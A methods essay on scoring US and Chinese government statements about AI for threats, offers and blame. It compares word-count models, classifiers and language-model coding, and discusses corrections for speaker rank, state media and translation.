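Wordscores starts from reference texts whose positions the researcher chooses. Suppose the researcher places a set of sanctions announcements at -1 and a set of joint communiqués at +1. If "countermeasures" occurs eight times per 10,000 words in the announcements and twice per 10,000 in the communiqués, its score is (0.8 × -1) + (0.2 × +1) = -0.6. A new statement gets the average score of its words.

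For the invented statement, suppose that "opposes" scores -0.8, "controls" and "countermeasures" -0.6, "willing" and "talks" +0.6, "welcomes" and "cooperation" +0.8, and all other words zero. "Controls" occurs three times, so the total is -0.4 and the average is -0.01. The average is close to zero partly because most words in any text are neutral, so researchers usually stretch the scores of new texts. A worse problem is that "controls" contributes -1.8 by itself, only because the hostile reference texts discuss controls. A promise to lift the controls would also score -0.6 for each use of the word.

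Wordfish needs no reference texts. It treats the number of times a word appears in a text as a random count with an average that depends on the text's position:

yᵢⱼ ~ Poisson(λᵢⱼ), where λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ)

Here yᵢⱼ is how often word *j* appears in text *i*, and λᵢⱼ is how often the model expects it to appear. The term αᵢ adjusts for the length of the text, since longer texts contain more of every word, and ψⱼ adjusts for words that are common everywhere. The term θᵢ is the position of the text, and βⱼ measures how strongly the use of a word depends on that position, so it is near zero for "the" and large for a word that only one side uses. The program finds the values that make the observed counts most probable.

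Suppose that αᵢ + ψⱼ is -1 for both "talks" and "countermeasures", and that β is +1 for "talks" and -1 for "countermeasures". On average, a friendly text at θ = +1 should then contain "talks" exp(0) = 1 time and "countermeasures" exp(-2) = 0.14 times, and a hostile text at θ = -1 should have the reverse. The invented statement contains each word once, so its most likely position, judging by these two words, is 0. Wordfish would also place a bland statement that contains neither word at 0, so the score can't distinguish a statement with both an offer and a threat from one with neither.

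Wordfish also scales texts by the largest difference in their vocabulary, which may have nothing to do with hostility. In a collection of statements from both governments, that could easily be the difference between American and Chinese drafting. The White House's switch to the term "super intelligence" could look like a sudden change of position. Researchers should run Wordfish on one government's statements at a time and read the words with the largest β before naming the scale. It needs long texts, so it suits a month of pooled statements better than a 40-word text.

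### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from statements labeled by people which features of the text go with each label. It gives those features weights and turns the weighted total for a new statement into a probability that a label applies. Older classifiers use word counts as features, while newer ones start from a language model that already represents words in context.

If the classifier has to pick one label, it might give the invented statement a probability of 0.45 for a threat, 0.35 for an offer and 0.20 for criticism. It would then record the threat and drop the offer and the criticism. The researcher can avoid this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each kind of message. These classifiers might return 0.90 for a threat, 0.85 for an offer and 0.95 for criticism, and the researcher could record all three.

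Threats about AI, however, may be too rare to train a classifier like POLECAT's. Large language models also seem to be more accurate. Yang and colleagues had two assistants label about 1,200 questions and answers from press briefings and official statements, then used the labels to compare word lists, trained classifiers and several large language models. Qwen-3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best at every stage. The assistants agreed on the sentiment category only about 80 percent of the time, so small differences between methods in such a test would mean little.

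### A language model that reads each article

A large language model needs no training examples, only instructions. Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, used one to measure geopolitical risk, meaning the threat or escalation of wars, terrorism and tensions between states. They replaced an older index that counted keywords. (The older index has a correlation of only 0.005 with the US–China Tension index, so the latter isn't just a record of wars elsewhere.)

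A broad keyword search selects 4.6 million articles published from 1960 through 2025 in the New York Times, Washington Post and Chicago Tribune. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then reads the headline and first 2,000 characters of each article and rates its geopolitical risk from 0 to 1. The prompt defines geopolitical risk and describes five score bands. For example, "minor tensions, diplomatic disputes, or isolated incidents" belong between 0.2 and 0.4, and an imminent war above 0.8. The daily index is the sum of that day's scores divided by the number of articles the newspapers published, scaled to average 100 from 1985 to 2019.

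Iacoviello and Tong scored 1,050 articles by hand using the same definition, and their scores had a correlation of 0.812 with the model's. The two sets of scores agreed on whether an article contained any risk in 91.6 percent of cases, but most of those were easy cases where both scores were zero. Iacoviello and Tong's counts imply that the model had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.86 for articles with some risk. The older keyword index had a precision of 0.79, so having the model read the articles improved precision.

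Some of their other checks are also useful for scoring statements. When they ran the model again on the same articles, at least 98 percent of the scores were identical. Scores from four OpenAI models, including GPT-5, correlated with one another at between 0.86 and 0.94. But 26 percent of the articles were scored as showing some risk with GPT-4o, compared with 33 percent with GPT-5. A researcher who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the middle of a series would see the number of risky articles rise by more than a quarter, even if the underlying risk had not changed.

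Cutting the articles short lowered their average score slightly, from 0.153 to 0.129. Both this and POLECAT's length limit could matter more for long ministry statements.

The data page for *The AI-GPR Index* (2026) also offers monthly series for pairs of countries through March 2026. These series identify the initiator and the respondent, so they show direction, which the tension index does not. They still measure only risk, so an article on the invented statement would probably get the same score of 0.2 to 0.4 with or without the offer of talks.

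Official statements may also change before the news does. Yang and colleagues found that the tone of Chinese briefings on war helped to predict a newspaper index of China-related risk, but not the reverse, in models that covered at least the previous seven days. This evidence on timing is rough because the newspaper series appears to be monthly, with the same value repeated for every day. Their definition also excludes purely technological disputes, so their own index would miss many statements about chips.

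### How much a codebook helps

Telling a threat from a demand or a criticism requires more rules than scoring "risk", which takes one judgment per article. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open language models (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1) follow such rules. The models had to choose one of 15 PLOVER labels for each of 1,033 passages with a marked source and target.

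In the simplest condition, the models received only the label names. In the fullest, they also received definitions, worked examples and rules for cases that coders often confuse. The table shows the mean macro-F1 of the four models.

| Distinction | Label names only | Full codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation or conflict | 0.893 | 0.914 |
| Verbal or material cooperation or conflict | 0.597 | 0.808 |
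| All 15 labels | 0.457 | 0.633 |

Short definitions alone raised the score for the 15 labels to 0.574. A researcher who only wants to know whether a statement is friendly or hostile hardly needs a codebook, even with a small model. The rules matter for the finer distinctions that diplomacy depends on. Under PLOVER, for example, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest and ending it is a concession. A government can likewise announce, impose or lift countermeasures, using the same word each time.

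ZSP Tree, an older system with fixed rules, scored a macro-F1 of 0.824, higher than any of the small models. It checks whether a passage implies sentences that researchers wrote in advance, such as "[source] threatened [target]", then uses a decision tree to separate past events from planned ones. One test passage reports that Indonesian students "said they would stage mass demonstrations to demand political reforms". A simple comparison with the prewritten sentences picks "request", presumably because of the word "demand". The tree correctly picks "threaten" because the protest is still in the future. For small models, building the order of the questions into the program therefore seems to work better than putting every rule into one prompt.

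The models' labels also depended on the order of the codebook entries, which should not matter. When He and colleagues reversed the order in the full codebook, 21.2 percent of the labels changed in a subset of 312 passages. Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In a series with four AI statements a month, almost one label a month could depend on the order of the codebook.

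In another test, they swapped the names of the labels, so that the definition of a threat stood under the name "aid". Given a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, one setup still answered "threaten" instead of "aid". Scores in this test were between 0.064 and 0.191. The prompts still used the original names in other places, so the instructions contradicted each other, and the low scores don't prove that the models ignore definitions. With neutral names such as "LABEL_1", the full codebook still gave a score of 0.519, so the models were evidently using the definitions to some extent.

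All four models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so 0.633 does not show how well those would perform. He and colleagues did not test a frontier model, but for the four-way distinction they cite a 2023 GPT-4 result of 0.767, slightly below the 0.784 that Gemma 2 reached with short definitions. The newest model that Iacoviello and Tong compared was GPT-5, but they did not reorder their prompt. Newer models will probably follow a codebook much better, but anyone who uses one should still test whether the order of the entries changes its answers.

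### Gaps in the codebook

Even a model that follows every rule will produce bad data if the rules are incomplete. Halterman and Keith (2025) show in *What is a protest anyway?* how much definitions of protest can differ. CAMEO counts a hunger strike as a protest, but ACLED, a widely used dataset of political violence and protest, excludes hunger strikes and requires at least three participants. A human coder would ask about an unclear case, but a language model will usually give it a plausible label without flagging it as unclear.

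In simulations, Halterman and Keith found that a more accurate model does not remove bias from an incomplete definition. Statistical corrections based on human labels don't remove it either if the human coders used the same definition.

In AI diplomacy, the most obvious ambiguity in defining a threat is whether a vow to take "necessary measures" counts. Suppose that 20 of 100 Chinese statements name a specific countermeasure and another 30 promise only "necessary measures". China made 50 threats if the vague vows count and 20 if they don't. If only the vague vows become more common over time, measured hostility will rise under the broader definition but stay the same under the narrower one. The researcher has to choose a definition before scoring, because the model's output won't flag the ambiguity.

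Adding rules can also make a codebook harder for models to apply accurately. In *MDAF*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment by Halterman and Keith in which even the best models of the time did very badly with a codebook of 142 categories. Their framework, also called MDAF, divides the work into smaller questions. They applied it to texts about China from the government websites of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, from January 2009 to February 2025.

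The program first finds each statement or action in a passage and identifies its source and target. It then codes seven features, each with its own prompt:

- the country that the actor represents
- the actor's level of government
- the policy area
- the attitude toward the target
- the stated motive
- the stage, from bare intention to completed action
- whether the policy is unilateral, bilateral or multilateral

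For most features, the model first explains its answer in ordinary language, and a second request turns the explanation into a label.

Three doctoral students coded 356 items as a check. For attitude, this approach had an F1 score of 0.891, compared with 0.657 for one prompt that asked about everything. For stage, accuracy rose from 61 to 93 percent. The gain was largest for the detailed types of attitude. Among items whose broad class was right, the model picked the right type 76.6 percent of the time when it chose the class first and then saw only the types within it, compared with 16.9 percent when one prompt contained the whole list. The model got both levels right for only 65 percent of items.

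Asking a model to reason did not always help. He and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered macro-F1 for the 15 labels from 0.633 to 0.477. This may be because their small models had to reason and produce a formatted answer in the same response, which MDAF avoids, but that is only a guess because the models and tasks also differed.

The stage feature would be particularly useful for AI. From 2017 to 2024, 46 percent of the American items on China were only intentions, the highest share among the five countries. A series that gave intentions the same weight as completed actions would greatly overstate how much Washington did. MDAF has so far covered only Western governments, so its accuracy on Chinese statements is unknown.

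### When the model favors one country

A language model may also score the same act differently depending on which country performs it. *BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025) tested this with pairs of sentences that were identical except that one was about Russia and the other about Ukraine. The sentences covered 15 CAMEO categories, with a positive and a negative version of each. Five models rated the sentiment of each sentence from 0 to 100.

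On average, all five models rated Ukraine more favorably than Russia for both good and bad acts. The gap varied a lot between models and was smallest for Llama 3. GPT-4 was fairly even on positive acts but much less even on negative ones. Writing the sentences in Russian or Ukrainian made little difference. Telling the model to answer as a citizen of one of the countries had a stronger effect, so a prompt for scoring statements should not ask the model to answer as a Chinese or American diplomat.

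Some of the gap may come from the models' training text about the war. Russia invaded Ukraine, and a reader could reasonably find "Russia attacks" worse than "Ukraine attacks". But that background shouldn't affect a score that is supposed to depend on the statement alone. The five models are also old, and Filip and colleagues suggest the United States and China only as a subject for future work.

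A researcher can run the same test on AI statements by swapping the two countries' names and scoring both versions. In the invented statement, the United States would then condemn unfair Chinese controls. If the version with China as the speaker gets a higher threat score, the model is biased. A constant bias has little effect on comparisons of China's statements from one month to the next, because it affects both months equally, but it distorts any claim that one government is more hostile than the other. A researcher can also check for bias by scoring the same statements with one American and one Chinese model.

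### A procedure for AI statements

The unit of text should be one government's position toward one target on one subject, which is often only a sentence or two. The model should be given the whole statement for context but score one unit at a time. A reporter's question at a press briefing is also context and should never affect the score. In the exchange with Zhao Lijian, for instance, the harshest words, "despicable and shameless", came from the reporter, who was relaying the Russian minister's remarks.

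Each unit then gets four separate scores:

| Score | Offer | Threat | Blame | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None | None |
| 1 | General willingness to cooperate | Unspecified response, such as "necessary measures" | Concern or regret about an act | Vague, such as "if the US insists on going its own way" |
| 2 | Talks or cooperation on a named subject | A named type of response | Calls an act wrong, unfair or illegal | Names the act that would trigger the threat or offer |
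| 3 | A concrete concession, or a date for talks | A named response with a date or scope | Accuses the other government of hostile intent | Names the act and a deadline |

The invented statement scores 2 for its offer, 1 for its threat, 2 for blame and 2 for its condition. Vague vows have their own level, so a researcher can count threats from level 1 or from level 2 and see whether the conclusion changes. The highest score in each column is a better summary of the whole statement than the average, because averaging would let three mild complaints lower the score for a serious threat.

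The scoring itself takes five steps:

1. **Ask for one score at a time.** The model should also copy the words that justify the score, and a simple program can check that those words really appear in the statement. Chinese statements should go in as Chinese originals where possible.
2. **Fix the model version.** An open-weight model is safest because the researcher can keep a copy, whereas companies can change a model behind an online service without notice. If the version has to change, the whole series needs new scores.
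3. **Repeat and reorder.** Each question should run three times with the codebook in its original order, three times reversed and three times shuffled. Repeated runs alone aren't enough, since a model can give the same answer every time and still change it when the order changes.
4. **Send disagreements to a person.** If the nine answers differ, a human coder decides, and the researcher publishes how often this happened.
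5. **Swap the countries' names in a sample.** Any systematic gap between the two versions should appear next to the results.

Scoring the statements with a language model costs little. With 300 units a year, four scores and nine runs, the model produces 10,800 answers. Iacoviello and Tong paid about $0.0001 per article for GPT-4o-mini, and at that price a year of scoring would cost about a dollar. A frontier model would cost more, but still far less than the human coders, whose labels the researcher also needs to estimate and correct the remaining errors.

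The four scores should stay in separate columns, because adding them would let offers cancel threats, as happens with sums on the Goldstein scale.

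## Correcting for propaganda and translation

The four scores measure what a statement contains, but not who made it or for what audience. A vow of "necessary measures" gets a 1 for threat whether Xi Jinping makes it in a speech or a spokesperson makes it in reply to a reporter. The same statement can also get different scores in Chinese and in English. A series can therefore rise or fall because a different official spoke, state media published more, or a translator chose another word. American statements need the same corrections as Chinese ones.

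### Who speaks for China

Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, rank Chinese statements by the authority behind them. They studied how Beijing warns other countries before it uses military force, and they found three parallel ladders:

| Rank | Leaders | Official protests | People's Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
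| 2 | Politburo members, vice premiers | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| 3 | Heads of central party departments, ministers | Foreign ministry spokesperson's statement | Observer article |
| 4 | Provincial party chiefs, governors | Comment at a ministry press briefing | Other semi-official commentary |

People's Daily is the only newspaper that carries the official views of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and it does so only in certain formats, which exclude news reports and ordinary signed articles. Xinhua's commentary is authoritative only when the agency transmits it as an "authorized" statement. Godwin and Miller consider commentary in other papers too far from the central leadership to help in reading official warnings, so by their standard a Global Times headline about chips is weak evidence of policy.

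Commercial outlets reflect the government's priorities even less directly. The AI dialogue is seventh of the eight points in the official list of results from Xi's state visit in September 2026, but Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) put the AI channel in its headline. This shows what a business news editor thought readers would care about, so it shouldn't raise China's score.

Some commercial sites also add claims that neither government made. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) traces the AI incident channel to a near miss in the spring of 2026. American forces had begun an operation to board a Chinese cargo ship because an AI chatbot had wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. A senior analyst caught the mistake in time. The article concedes that neither government has linked the channel to the near miss, and infers the link from dates: CNN reported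 the near miss on 18 September, the talks in New York took place on the 20th, and the list of results came out on the 26th. This is weak evidence, since the leaders had already agreed to an AI dialogue in May. If American officials had known about the near miss since the spring, it could still explain the incident channel.

Two other details on the same page could mislead a machine coder. The page places the next session of the dialogue in Shenzhen, a location that appears in neither government's text. Its search summary also dates the near miss to September 2025, which contradicts the article below it.

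The ladders need some adapting for AI. They omit the commerce ministry, which makes many of China's statements on chips. The simplest solution is to rank its formal statements and its spokespeople the same as the foreign ministry's. The ladders are also more than a decade old, and formats change. In the 1960s, for example, People's Daily used observer articles where it later used commentator articles.

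Weighting statements by the speaker's rank can change the sign of a month's average. The ledger for November 2026 has two Chinese statements: the ministries' vow of countermeasures (-4.4) and Xi's request for coordination on AI safety (+3.4). Their plain average is -0.5. If Xi's statement counts four times as much as the ministries', the average becomes (4 × 3.4 - 4.4) ÷ 5 = +1.84.

Weighting all statements by the speaker's rank would make China look friendlier in every month with a summit, because leaders tend to be polite at summits and leave the complaints to their ministries. A researcher should instead keep one series for senior leaders and another for spokespeople. In November 2026, the two would have moved in opposite directions, and an average, weighted or not, would have hidden this.

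### Warning phrases in order

Godwin and Miller also list the stock phrases that Beijing uses to hint at military force, in roughly ascending order:

1. The other side is "playing with fire" and may get burned.
2. China has shown "the greatest restraint and forbearance", which nobody should mistake for weakness.
3. China "cannot stand idly by".
4. "How far will you go? We shall wait and see."
5. "China's forbearance has limits."
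6. The other side "will meet the punishment it deserves".
7. "Do not complain later" about a lack of clear warning.
8. China has been "driven beyond forbearance" and must counterattack.
9. China will not attack unless attacked, but if attacked it "will certainly counterattack".

In the border dispute with Vietnam, China's wording grew more severe as the speakers became more senior. Regional officials made the first protests in July 1978. On 7 November the foreign ministry used the phrase about restraint, and three days later People's Daily asked in an editorial how far Hanoi would go. On 25 December another editorial told Hanoi not to complain later. China attacked 54 days after that, on 17 February 1979.

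The phrases are a much weaker guide to whether China will act. In 1999, after Taiwan's president described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state", Beijing issued warnings at the highest levels of authority and sharpness but did not attack. Godwin and Miller also chose their cases from known confrontations, so their work can't measure how often Beijing uses the milder phrases and then does nothing. But across 22 foreign crises and disputes from 1949 to 2020, China was more likely to escalate when People's Daily had presented the dispute as more important.

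None of the nine phrases mentions trade, and the list includes neither "necessary measures" nor "countermeasures". To build a similar ladder for chips, a researcher would have to record which phrase each ministry used in earlier trade disputes and what China did in the following months. Until someone does this, there is no good reason to treat "countermeasures" as a more serious warning than "necessary measures", except where the ministry names the countermeasure.

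### What tough talk gains at home

A government may also threaten another country mainly to please its own citizens. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other reminded some respondents of selected recent events. Respondents then rated their government's performance.

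Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out. So a vague threat can bring a government some support at little risk.

In survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that empty threats and commitments brought the government substantial disapproval, because people worried about China's international reputation. The apparent conflict with Weiss and Dafoe probably comes from how the threats were worded. Guo Jiakun's "necessary measures" is about as vague as a threat can be, so it is closer to what Weiss and Dafoe call bluster.

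A rise in vague threats is weak evidence that China intends to retaliate, since Beijing would have a reason to make them even if it planned to do nothing. A threat that specifies a measure and a date is better evidence. The codebook's threat score already separates the two kinds, and a researcher should report a count for each.

The experiments are limited evidence about AI. Islands and borders arouse stronger feelings than licenses for graphics chips, so the public may not notice whether Beijing follows through on a chip threat. Some respondents may also have been careful about criticizing their government. Disapproval in a survey matters to leaders only if it has consequences, though Li and Chen report qualitative evidence that citizens have several ways to express it.

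A text's audiences are hard to separate. Chubb and Wang (2023), in *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs*, ask whether governments play up crises to mobilize, threaten, divert or pacify. They argue that analysts have often treated complementary explanations as competing ones. The same editorial can reassure Chinese readers and warn American officials, so the language of a text is only a rough guide to its audience.

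Chinese messages for domestic and foreign audiences can differ a lot. Before the September talks, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. Those articles would probably score as hostile, or at least boastful, even though Beijing was about to join the talks. For foreign readers, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026) carried Guo's remark of 28 September that China would keep talking to Washington about AI.

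Guo's remark was also a reply to a reporter, who had asked whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo first defended the United Nations as the main channel for that. The dataset should label replies separately, because a government chooses the subject and timing of a statement it issues unprompted, but not those of a spokesperson's answer at a daily briefing.

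### American messaging by the same standard

The White House also writes for its own public. Its fact sheet on the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), promises results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". Its fact sheet for September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), opens with the words "Delivering for Americans". A word list would score both as very friendly toward China, even though much of the enthusiasm is about the president's own success.

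Other accounts of the May summit were less positive. Trump spoke of "fantastic trade deals" as the summit ended, but China's foreign ministry would neither confirm nor deny what he had said, according to Taipei Times (2026). The Heritage Foundation counted "few major new deals". Bishop (2026), in *US-China summit outcomes*, compared the fact sheet with the Chinese commerce ministry's statement and found that they didn't fully match. For example, only the American side mentioned agreement on Iran and North Korea. When only one government reports a joint agreement, the coder should record it as that government's claim, and recode it as a joint act if the other government confirms it.

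Omissions can distort a score as much as boasting does. The White House's readout (its official summary) of the 14 May meeting left out Taiwan. China's foreign ministry quoted Xi's warning that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to Fox News (2026). Anyone who scored only the American readout would have missed the summit's most serious disagreement. The next day, in an interview that Bishop quotes, Trump called a pending arms sale to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", a phrase that a keyword filter for "chip" would wrongly count as a reference to semiconductors.

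AI is missing from the May fact sheet too, although the leaders had agreed to hold an AI dialogue. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's readouts explicitly mentioned the contest over technology. A series built from fact sheets and readouts alone would have no AI entry for the summit. When a readout doesn't mention AI, the dataset should record a missing value rather than a zero, because a zero would mean that the two sides discussed AI and said nothing friendly or hostile.

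American officials also differ among themselves more openly than Chinese officials do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the September visit, Kratsios supported the new dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". (His use of "globalist" slightly supports the *globalist* version of Trump's November remark.) Treasury Secretary Bessent, by contrast, has mostly talked about preventing accidents and misunderstandings.

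Suppose Kratsios's statements average 2 for blame and Bessent's average 0. If Kratsios makes three statements in October and Bessent makes one, the American average is 1.5. If Kratsios makes one in November and Bessent makes three, the average is 0.5. American blame appears to have fallen by two thirds, although neither official has changed position.

Speeches to voters need similar care. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called an American executive's warnings about AI "fearmongering" to help the United States. The immediate target of both attacks was someone in an argument about regulation, and the rival country served mainly as the villain. Such remarks belong in a separate column for domestic argument, as do remarks at campaign rallies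 that don't announce a policy toward China. Otherwise, American hostility will seem to rise every two years around the congressional elections.

American and Chinese warning phrases also deserve equal treatment. Godwin and Miller point out that Washington has its own escalating series of warnings, from "no option has been taken off the table" to "no other option but military force". If a coder scores the Chinese formulas on a special scale but the American ones as ordinary speech, the comparison will be biased.

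### When one government quotes the other

On 24 September, Xi and Trump met in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes. According to the Chinese readout, Trump told Xi that the two countries should "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". Hours earlier, Trump had posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes both and notes that the White House had not published a readout by the next morning.

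On the codebook's offer scale, the words in the Chinese readout would score 2 and Trump's post would score 0. Trump may well have said both things, but Chinese officials chose which of his words to publish and had an interest in showing that he agreed with Xi.

The White House likewise attributes statements to Xi in its own accounts. According to its May readout, Xi expressed interest in buying more American oil, and according to its September fact sheet, both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence". For both sides, a quotation should count as a signal from the government that published it. It can count as the other leader's signal once that leader's own government has published something similar.

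### How the volume of state media moves a score

News-based measures have a further problem, because a government that controls many outlets can change an average just by publishing more. In this invented example, articles about US–China relations come from two groups of outlets, and neither group changes its tone:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state outlets | 300 articles, tone +1 | 600 articles, tone +1 |
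| All other outlets | 700 articles, tone -2 | 700 articles, tone -2 |
| Average of all articles | -1.10 | -0.62 |

In the example, relations seem to improve by almost half a point only because Chinese state media doubled their output. Recomputing tone without Chinese outlets, as the GDELT Project does, is a good check for this. The recomputed average stays at -2 in both months, so the researcher can trace the apparent improvement to the extra state media coverage.

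Leaving out Chinese outlets altogether would be a mistake, because a burst of friendly articles in the state press may itself be a signal of Chinese intentions. The researcher should publish the average with and without Chinese outlets, along with the number of articles in each group.

Sorting by outlet also fails when outlets share texts. On 26 September, Xinhua's Chinese list of the eight results was on the business site Yicai by 15:54, and Caixin had its own report 12 minutes later. Xinhua's English flash, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), followed at 17:24 and the full English list at 21:51. One agreement had produced four items in six hours, before any foreign newspaper had copied them. Beijing Review's article on Guo's remark was also a Xinhua text. The filter should identify the original author of each text and count the text once.

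State media can also reduce their coverage of foreign affairs. From 2013, the number of People's Daily articles on the subject fell from more than 14,000 a year to fewer than 7,000, while China's foreign policy became more active. As with Reuters' cutbacks, this drop in coverage could have halved a count of hostile articles without any change in hostility.

### The September 2026 texts side by side

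The two governments' accounts of their AI agreement make a good test because they describe the same commitments and came out on the same weekend. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese government's English version, and Yicai's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) contains the Chinese original.

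| Point | White House | Chinese government, in English | Chinese original | Should a coder count the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" | 人工智能, artificial intelligence | Only in a note on vocabulary |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it | 同意建立, agree to establish | Yes, as a difference in stage |
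| Time of the next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月, November this year | Yes, as a difference in deadline |
| Name for the session | "exchange" | "exchange" | 对话, dialogue | No |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel" | The same | 沟通渠道, communication channel | No |

The most visible difference, in vocabulary, is also the least important, because the choice of word does not change what either government promised to do about AI. Beijing seems to have let Trump use the word without adopting it.

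The second difference could matter more, because "established" describes something finished and "agree to establish" describes a promise. A coder whose codebook has a column for stage would mark the American text "completed" and the Chinese text "intended". Beijing already counted the September trade talks as the first session, so its weaker wording probably doesn't show reluctance. The coder should record the difference and check whether later statements repeat it.

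A session in October would have kept the White House's promise but not Beijing's. A session in late November would keep Beijing's, and most readers would say it kept the American one too, although a strict reader might take "by November" to mean before the month began. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the session was set for that month. The Korea Times had taken the American sentence to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which would mean that the two sides kept the American promise on 19 November.

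Both texts score 3 for offer, because they give a date for talks, and 0 for threat, blame and condition. A tone score or a keyword filter could give different results for the two texts, so their matching results here are some evidence in favor of the four scores.

The last two rows show that the Chinese government's English version is closer to the American text than to the Chinese original, since "exchange" and "bilateral" appear in both English texts but have no equivalent in the Chinese sentences. The White House posted its fact sheet at 11:29 a.m. Beijing time, more than four hours before the list appeared on Yicai. The two governments may have agreed on an English draft, or Chinese translators may have followed the American one. Either way, the English version isn't an independent translation. Someone who compared only the two English texts would overestimate how closely the governments'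 own wording matches.

The same documents differ more on Iran than on AI. According to the White House, the leaders agreed that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", which is a prohibition. In the Chinese version, Iran "should honor its commitment" not to develop one, which is a reminder of a promise. The smaller difference on AI is a good reason to score the AI agreement as a joint act.

### What translation changes

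Official translations are safer to use than those by news agencies. Godwin and Miller treat Chinese leaders' words as fully authoritative when Chinese media publish them, in Chinese or another language, because officials have checked the text. They advise caution about quotations in foreign media because Chinese officials have not checked the translation.

On 11 November the Russian agency Sputnik reported the same speech by Bessent in English and Chinese. Its English report said that the United States and China had launched "a new dialogue" on AI, while its Chinese report said they had launched 新一轮对话, "a new round of dialogue" (*美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*, 2026). A coder might enter the Chinese version as a consultation (+1.0), because a new round implies earlier ones, but the English version as an intent to meet (+4.0), because a new dialogue sounds like the start of something. Bessent spoke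 in English, so the coder should use the Treasury's transcript instead of either report.

Some Chinese words have no single English equivalent. In the offer of an AI communication channel, 事件 can mean "incident" or simply "event". The official English has "AI incidents", which suggests accidents and emergencies. A machine translation could easily produce "a communication channel for AI events", which could be read as referring to conferences. A language model that read only this translation might give the offer a lower score.

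Published tests suggest that machine translation does little harm to methods that count words. In *No Longer Lost in Translation*, De Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher (2018) put original speeches from European Parliament debates through Google Translate and compared the results with professional English translations. The two sets of texts contained very similar words, and topic models found very similar subjects in them.

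This is encouraging for a measure of what statements are about, such as a filter for AI, but much less so for a measure of threats. The languages in the test were European, and Chinese differs far more from English. Word counts can also miss important errors. If a translation of the invented statement in the previous section dropped the word "If" from its last sentence, the word count would change by only one, but the condition score would fall from 2 to 0 and a conditional threat would become an unconditional one. Translation software has improved greatly since 2018, so such errors are probably rarer now. Researchers still have to measure them, because a few could change the result for a month that has only four statements.

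China's ministries publish many of their statements in both languages, which makes the check fairly easy. The researcher takes 100 such statements and scores three versions of each: the Chinese original, the official English and a machine translation of the original. Suppose the average threat score is 1.2 for the originals, 1.0 for the official English and 0.9 for the machine translations. The gap of 0.2 between the originals and the official English may come from officials softening their language for foreign readers, which is worth studying in its own right. The gap of 0.3 between the originals and the machine translations is measurement error, provided the model scores both languages equally well. A bilingual coder should test this by scoring some of the originals.

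As with the scoring model, the researcher should use one version of the translation software throughout, or retranslate the whole series if the version changes. Neither is possible with GDELT's translated coverage, so any jump in the translated articles that doesn't also appear in the English ones is suspect.

### Correcting the series

Most of these problems have the same remedy, which is to record who said something, to whom and in what language, and to keep the resulting scores apart. Each unit of text needs these columns beside its four scores:

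- the speaker and the speaker's rank, from 1 to 4
- the channel, such as a formal statement, a press briefing, a fact sheet or a campaign speech
- the likely audience, foreign or domestic
- the language of the original and of the version scored
- whether the speaker was answering a question
- whether the other government has confirmed any joint claim

Separate series for every combination would have too little data. Two governments, four ranks, two audiences and two languages make 32 combinations, so 300 units a year would leave about nine in each. Two ranks, senior and routine, are enough for most purposes. The researcher can use the other columns to check the results. If a change disappears when the researcher leaves out campaign speeches or replies to reporters, it probably came from a shift in the mix of texts.

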